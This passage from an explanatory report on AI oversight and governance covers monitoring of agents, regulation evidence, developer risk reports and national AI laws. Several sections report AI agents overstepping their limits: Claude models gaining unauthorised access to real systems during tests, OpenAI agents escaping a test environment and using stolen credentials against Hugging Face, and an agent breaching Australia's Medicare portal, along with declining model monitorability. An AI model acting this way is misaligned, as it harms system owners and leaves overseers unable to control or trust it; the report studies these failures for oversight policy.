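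The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has enough time and context. Reducing the number of requests would not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This suggests they had learned where to direct their attention, though it doesn't show that they interrupted at the right moments.

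### Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

Nobody can read everything an agent does in a task with thousands of steps, so developers use other AI models as monitors. The monitors read the agent's actions, and often the reasoning text it produces while planning, and can block a suspicious step or refer it to a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

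On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. An earlier report by the institute, summarised in its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade.

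This trend threatens overseers' access to information, the most basic condition for oversight. An engineer with full authority and a working stop button cannot respond to harmful behaviour that never appears in the logs or triggers an alert, and more training would not help her much.

It also limits how far anyone should rely on Anthropic's 89% figure. The commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, and a model that is harder to monitor could cause harm through steps that look routine. In separate tests, the automated check missed 7% of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had improved it. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figure is not an estimate of failures in ordinary use. A monitor that works for one model may not work for the next, so developers would need to retest it for each new model.

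### Setting limits before an agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an agent. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of email messages per hour for a research leader. She saves little time if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews monthly statistics, she may discover too late that the agent has sent unpublished results to a journalist.

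They propose that she set the agent's rules, constraints and values in advance, and specify when it must refer a decision to her. She might let it schedule meetings and decline routine invitations, forbid it from sharing unpublished work, and require it to ask her before answering any journalist. Afterwards, she would inspect what it had done and why, and revise the rules.

A human assistant would learn many of these rules from colleagues, and the research leader could ask whether the assistant understood why they mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method is reliable for an AI agent, so people must state their expectations more explicitly. They say this would supplement intervention during a task, which the agent's rules would trigger when necessary.

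Claude Code already does something similar. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent cannot make progress, the program goes back to asking its user for approval. Organisations can also add actions that the automated check must always block.

Setting limits in advance also has drawbacks. The research leader might forget to mention grant applications, or write "confidential" without specifying which documents. The agent might ignore a correctly written rule, and she might miss this when she reads the logs. Anthropic's data suggest that people often set very loose limits. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

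Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets an agent's limits should answer for what it does, even when not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. That seems fair for someone who chose the agent and its permissions, but not for an employee who had to accept her employer's settings. Holding her responsible could recreate the problem Elish described, in which a person takes the blame for a system she did not really control.

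The argument for setting limits is mostly theoretical, and Baum and colleagues do not offer an experiment showing that limits reduce harm. But some limits depend much less on anyone's attention. For example, an agent without access to the payroll system cannot change salaries through it, even when its overseer is tired. The access controls still have to work, and they prevent only the harms that somebody thought to block.

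### Which oversight suits which system

The evidence supports different arrangements depending on how good the system is, how fast it works and how much the overseer knows.

| System | Best-supported form of oversight | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to experts who outperform the AI | Experts decide, using the AI as a second opinion | Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people |
| Scoring system that outperforms staff, as in some lending | Staff add missing facts and review uncertain cases, while others monitor outcomes across groups | Few experiments have tested this whole arrangement |
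| AI agent that takes many small steps | Limited permissions and automated checks, with human approval of plans and irreversible actions | People may set loose limits or approve dangerous actions |
| Frontier model used as an autonomous agent | Restricted access and several layers of monitoring, with people who investigate alerts and can halt the system | Monitoring may become less reliable with newer models |

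The evidence is strongest against asking one person to approve a long series of outputs from a system that is usually right. Evidence about reviewing statistics and setting limits is weaker, partly because most experiments have studied individual decisions, so a bank that checks refusal rates every month still needs to test whether its staff notice worrying patterns and respond in time.

These experiments support Green's proposal to test the person and the system together before deploying the system for serious decisions. The test should use a realistic workload and measure both how many of the system's errors the person catches and how many of its correct decisions the person wrongly changes. If nobody can react quickly enough to prevent serious harm, the deployer should restrict what the system can do or not use it.

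## Do internal processes change what organisations do?

Laws that make companies plan how to control their risks have reduced pollution and probably made meat safer, even though many companies followed them badly. There is much less evidence on AI. Leading developers have safety processes but sometimes don't follow them, and few people have measured whether the processes reduce harm.

It takes different evidence to show that a process exists, that staff follow it and that it reduces harm. Suppose the bank has a written policy of suspending its loan-screening system when refusals suddenly rise. An inspector can confirm that the policy exists by reading it. To find out whether the bank follows it, she has to identify the weeks when refusals suddenly rose and check whether staff suspended the system. To find out whether the policy protects applicants, she has to compare wrongful refusals at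 this bank with those at similar banks without one.

### When management-based regulation should work

A government can regulate a company's methods, its results or its planning. A food regulator, for example, could require a particular refrigerator, set a limit on bacteria in the finished product, or make the company work out where its food could become contaminated and how to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, expect rules on planning to work better than the other two when results are hard to measure and companies or their technology vary so much that no single method suits them all. The regulator also has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one and punish companies that don't carry theirs out.

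The bank's loan system meets these conditions only partly, because a regulator can measure lending results directly. Frontier models meet the first two much more fully, but few regulators can judge a frontier developer's safety plan.

Companies also need a reason to plan properly. Coglianese and Lazer divide the problem into whether a company will pay for a study of the risks and whether it will act on the findings. The government's task depends on which of these the company would do anyway.

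| Would the company study the risk unprompted? | Would it act on the findings? | What the government must enforce | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Loan fraud, which costs the bank money |
| No | Yes | The study | Errors in old records that turn out to be cheap to fix and profitable |
| Yes | No | Action | A study of profits that uncovers bias which is expensive to correct |
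| No | No | Both | Harm to applicants who will never learn why the bank refused them |

They think companies most often lack enough reason to do either. Enforcing action alone can backfire, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose a study would cost the bank $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the bank pays for the study. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator would make the bank fix for $2 million. The bank would then expect to lose $100,000 plus the cost of the study, so it would rather not do the study.

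The regulator can change the bank's decision only if the expected penalty for skipping the study exceeds $150,000. If inspectors catch one offender in 20, the fine must exceed $3 million. The maximum fine under Korea's AI law is less than 1% of that, so a Korean bank in this position would expect to save money by skipping the study unless it feared suspension or bad publicity.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI. They argue that guardrails work when everyone uses the same road, but AI systems differ in design, training data and use, and they keep changing. Fixed rules can easily miss their target. For example, if a regulator bans lenders from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from applicants' postcodes.

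They would therefore have each company keep its AI on a "leash", meaning a risk management plan that the company keeps revising and that regulators or auditors can examine. To decide which uses need this, they first ask whether the same task would warrant regulation if a person did it. Lending clearly would, unlike recommending films. They would still allow precise rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when somebody asks how to harm themselves.

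Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona on a dark night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify what she was, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night, which is plausible, but only if the reviewer had thought to ask about darkness.

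The variety of AI systems is a good argument against detailed rules, but it doesn't show that planning works. Coglianese and Crum rely on evidence from other industries for that, and they accept that good results are never guaranteed.

### Evidence from pollution, food and chemical plants

The best-designed study concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not specify the goals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those covered by the laws with the rest. The covered factories cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

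A nationwide trend towards cleaner production cannot explain the difference, because factories elsewhere serve as a comparison. The states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution, and the factories reported the data themselves. But *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, using differences in when states adopted them.

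The effect may well fade, since a factory is likely to find the cheapest improvements when it makes its first plan. Coglianese and Crum say companies need to keep updating their plans to prevent risk management from decaying.

The Massachusetts law is a more doubtful success. It requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but leaves them free to ignore the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state partly credited the law for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in emissions. But emissions also fell by more than the national average in many New England states without comparable programmes, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

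Food safety provides the best evidence on whether companies follow their plans. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set and monitor a limit at each one, and record what they did. This approach is called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points).

In 2000 and 2001, the department examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them, the plant had not fully analysed its hazards, the step on which the rest of the system depended. Every plant had inspectors, but most lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was good and could only check whether staff followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take them up to five more years.

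A different agency oversaw fish processors and visited them only once a year. During about half of these visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

Meat nevertheless became safer. Salmonella was about 10% to 60% less common than before the rules, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven main bacteria tracked by US health authorities fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001, although many foods can cause these illnesses. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such comparisons do not control for other causes. The department also set direct limits on Salmonella and tested for it, so some of the improvement may have come from those limits rather than from the companies' plans. Still, even badly followed plans may have helped, perhaps because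 many companies had never looked for these hazards before.

The evidence on industrial accidents is weaker. US regulators made chemical plants analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it, and damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the main workplace safety rule dates from 1992, so half of that period came before it.

These industries resemble AI in different ways.

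| Field | Similarity to AI | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Factories vary greatly, and managers know more than inspectors | Releases can be weighed, and reducing waste often saves money |
| Meat and fish | An inspector can't see contamination by looking at the product | The hazards are well known, and laboratories can test for them |
| Chemical accidents | Failures are rare, severe and arise from complex systems | Engineers understand explosions far better than developers understand why a model misbehaves |

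In the research on symbolic compliance, diversity training was easy for employers to document but achieved little. The bank could document a course on automation bias just as easily, and assume without checking that it affected lending decisions.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more detailed evidence about its processes, including its mistakes, than most AI developers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). As part of this argument, the company considers it unlikely that the models are very capable of acting covertly, and very unlikely that they have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to stop much of the harm if some of these judgements are wrong.

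METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore assess the report's reasoning and evidence, but they did not observe whether staff followed the procedures it described.

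The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

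METR's agreement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's processes reduce harm. A company whose models cannot yet do catastrophic damage would pose little risk even with poor processes, but the protection from limited capabilities will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic itself thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive, undetected misalignment.

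METR acknowledged that the review was also fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. But a right of veto matters even when unused, because the public might never hear about a suppressed review.

The risk report also disclosed that some processes had failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes a gap in the automated filters relevant to known chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. The company also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists further lapses, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

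These disclosures are embarrassing, but they also suggest that someone inside the company looks for problems and is allowed to report them. A developer that has disclosed no lapses may have looked less hard, so comparing companies by the number of failures they admit would favour those that are least open about them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that people's opinions of Anthropic depend partly on how hard they think AI safety is. If safety mainly takes excellent operations and people who care about the future, Anthropic has some sloppy operations but could probably fix them. If safety also requires solving much harder technical problems, even a company that followed every procedure might build a dangerous model.

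### How an outside review uncovered a missed incident

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the outside company that built the test environments had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents.

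That scan missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to around 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

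This is some of the best available evidence that external assurance can improve an internal process. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident, not METR, but they might not have found it in August if they hadn't had to prepare the material for somebody else. The wider search is reassuring, though it relied on one of Anthropic's models to judge the transcripts, and that model could share blind spots with the models it was checking.

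Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed these incidents, and another during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, partly on "a failure of operational security". It also cited the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company announced changes to its practices. Whether these reduce harm will have to be judged by how later models behave in comparable tests, rather than by the number of new procedures.

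### Closer access, with redactions

METR later gained much more access to Anthropic. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from October, six METR staff received company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any right to veto publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact non-public information.

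The first results concerned the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An early warning threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. According to the security blog, Anthropic's best tests of models on research tasks had "saturated", meaning that the models did too well for the tests to measure further progress. The company had also updated its threshold since its previous risk report. There may be good reasons to do this as understanding improves, but a company that both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it needs someone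 else to check.

Outside criticism had already changed at least one document. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. Such a revision could improve the report's argument without any change in the company's practices.

The redactions limit what outsiders can learn from this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, but let them state their main conclusions freely. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible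 interpretations. A government inspector bound by secrecy could examine such evidence without publishing it.

### Incident reporting at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and that METR published a detailed report in late August.

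The company made the incident public, invited outsiders to investigate and let them publish their findings within about two months, all of which a good reporting process should include. The process did not prevent the break-in, and it is too early to say whether it will prevent another.

The number of published incidents also cannot show whether internal processes change what a developer does. If a developer doubled its use of agents and halved their rate of misbehaviour, it would have the same number of incidents to report. If it also improved its detection, it would report more incidents even though its agents had become safer. A regulator would also need to know how much the agents worked, how the company searched for misconduct, and how many incidents it first learned about from outsiders.

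Employees are the people most likely to notice a problem that the official process has missed. Coglianese and Lazer discuss the worry that companies will falsify safety records if whistleblowers have no protection, since an inspector mostly sees what the company wrote down. Coglianese and Crum point to US aviation's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots, and think something similar could work for AI.

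### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed safety team members "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

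The three gave different accounts of what had happened. Korbak said the company told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believes the three lost their jobs because they put safety before the company's near-term interests.

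In their letter, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They also said the abrupt dismissals, and how people inside and outside the company had talked about them, were making current employees afraid to speak up.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI could have found serious breaches that it cannot describe without revealing confidential information or risking a lawsuit. It could also have enforced vague rules against people whose work had become inconvenient. A company that lets outsiders see its secrets needs rules about what staff may share, so METR's involvement does not by itself make the dismissals improper.

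The dismissals may discourage internal dissent whichever side is right about them. An engineer still at OpenAI knows that the company dismissed three safety researchers, and that one of them says it was over his contact with an outside evaluator. She doesn't know precisely what he did wrong. If she notices something that METR ought to hear about, saying nothing is safest for her career, even if OpenAI would have been happy for her to pass it on.

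An anonymous reporting channel, like the one California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide, would only partly help her. It suits someone who wants to raise a concern secretly, but Korbak's contact with METR was an official part of his job. Staff in his position need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, a quick way to get an answer in doubtful cases and, if they are dismissed, a review by someone who does not report to the managers involved. OpenAI could adopt all of these without disclosing anything about the three cases.

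### Ordinary deployers

Researchers know much less about the banks, retailers and hospitals that deploy AI. Much of the research on AI governance inside organisations consists of interviews and workshops in which practitioners describe what they think of their employer's rules. This can show why staff resent a procedure, but people do not always report accurately whether they follow it.

The in-depth reviews of 47 American meat plants are a good model for testing whether internal processes change what organisations do. A regulator could choose 50 employers that use hiring software and compare each one's AI policy with the software's logs. If a policy requires a recruiter to read a sample of low-scoring CVs every week, the logs should record somebody opening them. Fifty employers is a small sample, but if 44 of them had serious gaps, that would show that having a policy does not prove good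 practice.

Measuring the effect on harm requires a comparison like Bennear's, and the uneven timing of AI laws may provide one. Korea's duties for hiring tools are already in force, though with little enforcement so far, while the EU's have not started. Researchers could follow qualified candidates whom the software rejects, in countries with and without active enforcement, and see whether wrongful rejections become rarer where the duties apply. They would have to start collecting data before the EU's duties begin to have a baseline.

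## Do principles work without legal force, and what does legal force cost?

Voluntary commitments have led many AI developers to publish safety policies, but the companies decide how much to promise and risk little if they break those promises. Outsiders can enforce binding duties, though governments have barely begun to do so. Korea is deferring most penalties, the EU has postponed its main duties on high-risk systems, and California has sued OpenAI under laws much older than the state's AI safety statute.

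### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

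Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, which suggests that about eight signatories still had not published one ten months after the deadline. Publication is also the easiest commitment to check. The summit did not prompt every framework, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 54%, so companies could already have written much better frameworks.

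These scores measure how much a framework commits the company to do, compared with a demanding benchmark, not the percentage of promises the company kept. A company that scored 34% could be ignoring its framework, while one that scored 10% could be doing everything in its shorter one. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped develop the benchmark, so the low scores partly reflect the group's view of good risk management.

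Some of the most important internal processes were among the weakest areas. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored nothing on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make or veto that decision. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

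It is therefore impossible to say whether the companies kept many of the commitments. Even a fairly specific allegation can go unresolved. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was honouring the commitments, and no authority was responsible for deciding who was right.

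The frameworks were still useful to legislators. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both require such frameworks, and their drafters could build on what companies had already written. Voluntary commitments may work better as a starting point for later law than as a substitute for it.

### Australia: proposed guardrails, voluntary guidance and a breach

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. They included assigned accountability, risk management, testing, records, and human control or intervention, so human oversight and internal safety processes would both have become legal duties. Ministers consulted on whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law for existing regulators to apply, or write a separate AI act. They also published a voluntary standard with nearly identical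 guardrails so companies could prepare.

The Australian government did not introduce a bill to enact its proposed mandatory guardrails. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law. In October, the government replaced the voluntary standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption. One of the guidance's six practices is to "maintain human control", and others cover accountability, risk management and testing. A national plan published in December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

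In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, it accessed "public and non-public files". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government as well as at OpenAI.

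The breach is a poor test of the voluntary guidance, which the government wrote for organisations adopting AI. A hospital that followed all six practices could not have stopped an agent run by an American developer. The 2024 proposal would have covered developers of general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether it would have applied to an agent operating from abroad. The breach is better evidence against relying on companies to report their own incidents, since the government did not know for about three months that it needed to look for damage.

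In late September, the government was considering laws from 2027 that might require AI companies to report breaches, according to *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to Australian parliamentarians and described new internal safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). On 10 November, ministers announced plans for a regulator and mandatory protections. Despite its many proposals, Australia had by then enacted none of the AI-specific duties below.

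| Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten mandatory guardrails, including human control | Proposed in 2024, never enacted |
| Six practices, including human control | Published in 2025, voluntary |
| AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties | Announced, not enacted |
| Mandatory safety and security duties, with independent checks and rapid reporting of cyber incidents | Announced, not enacted |
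| Criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | An option in a government review |

The government says it has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and begun to implement them. But the recommendation on criminal law is that agencies "consider options" for reform, so accepting it does not commit ministers to creating a new offence. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

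The proposed offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. That would give developers a strong reason to have good internal processes and be able to prove it. But courts would have to distinguish compliance programmes that work from ones that only look convincing on paper, a problem Krawiec described in corporate crime. The new regulator would need experts to make the same distinction. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those experts were in the plan.

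### Korea's first year

South Korea has duties in force, but the government has put guidance before penalties. A large cloud company could easily like this approach, and Sim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business considers the Korean law a useful reference for other countries. Guidance gives companies time to learn, but with fines deferred for a year, we cannot yet tell whether they would change anyone's behaviour.

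Much of the law's first year has been spent working out which systems it covers. Kim reports that companies do not know whether the rules on loan assessment also cover setting insurance premiums or investing customers' money automatically, or whether the rules on hiring also cover other personnel decisions.

Some companies are considering their own category for "medium-risk" services, which may fall outside the high-impact definition but could still harm consumers. This is an encouraging response to an unclear law, but it is voluntary, and a company under financial pressure could drop it.

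Small companies have had a harder time. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98% of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The Act was not yet in force and the government had not settled all the details, so many start-ups could hardly have been ready. But the duties apply to companies of every size, including those with no compliance team.

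Lee recommends ending the grace period, rather than extending it, by phasing in enforcement with larger penalties. At least one legislator had wanted a delay until January 2029.

The nine amending bills filed in summer 2026 would tighten some duties and relax others. According to Ahn, one would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would require public bodies to conduct security reviews before using AI. A third would remove the duty to label images when AI has only helped with simple edits such as colour correction. In early August, seven of the bills were before a parliamentary committee and two were still at the public notice stage.

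Jeong Jun-hwa, the parliamentary researcher who wants records detailed enough to reconstruct accidents, also thinks the Act deals too little with compensation for victims. But he advised legislators to assess the likely effects of any new duty before adding it. That is harder because the first year produced no enforcement to study.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's main duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It argued that technical standards and guidance were late and that many countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Without a delay, companies would have faced penalties without knowing exactly how to comply, and some might have paid consultants for work that later standards made useless.

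In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also called for a two-year pause. They said unclear and overlapping rules were damaging Europe's ability to compete. The final law postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the wider package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They feared that legislators would weaken protections in the name of simplification. For high-risk AI, a rejected job applicant must wait longer for the protection of a trained overseer and a documented risk assessment, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

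For some tools, the delay could become a permanent exemption. The AI Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties for as long as it does not significantly change the design. Most software changes often, which limits the problem, but the exemption gives companies a reason not to make major improvements.

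The missing standards were a good reason to postpone the developer's duties, because a company designing a stop function or a risk management system needs to know what an inspector will accept. They were a weaker reason to postpone the deployer's duties, because a retailer can appoint a competent recruiter, give her authority over the hiring tool and keep the tool's logs without a European standard. Legislators could have started the deployer's duties on time, perhaps with a period of guidance before fines. But a recruiter would have found it harder to oversee the tool if the developer had not yet provided proper instructions and controls.

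The same package also tightened the law in one area. From December 2026, according to the European Commission, the package will ban AI systems, such as "nudification" apps, that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content. A ban on a specific product needs much less supporting guidance than a duty to provide effective human oversight.

### California: alleged breaches of SB 53

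OpenAI has faced at least two public allegations that it broke SB 53, California's frontier AI law, since the law took effect in January 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's complaint about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with strong cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The second allegation, in September, is easier to check. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a framework in May, as the law requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or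 GPT-6 Astra. The group alleges at least three breaches of the law this year.

OpenAI again said it was complying. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it said the May document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This defence may be reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical" under the older policy. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess.

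SB 53 made a difference here even without a penalty. A missing risk tier would have been an embarrassment under the Seoul commitments, whereas under SB 53 California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The financial threat is still small, since three violations could cost at most $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold for large companies.

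An outside group also had to notice the omission. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. This works tolerably well when a table is missing from a public document, but it would be a poor way to catch a company that falsely claimed to have run a test.

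California's SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of its first year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting. This is probably because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

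OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A large developer can have mixed motives for such a request, since new rules also bind its competitors. But the request weakens the argument that frontier developers could not cope with stricter duties.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

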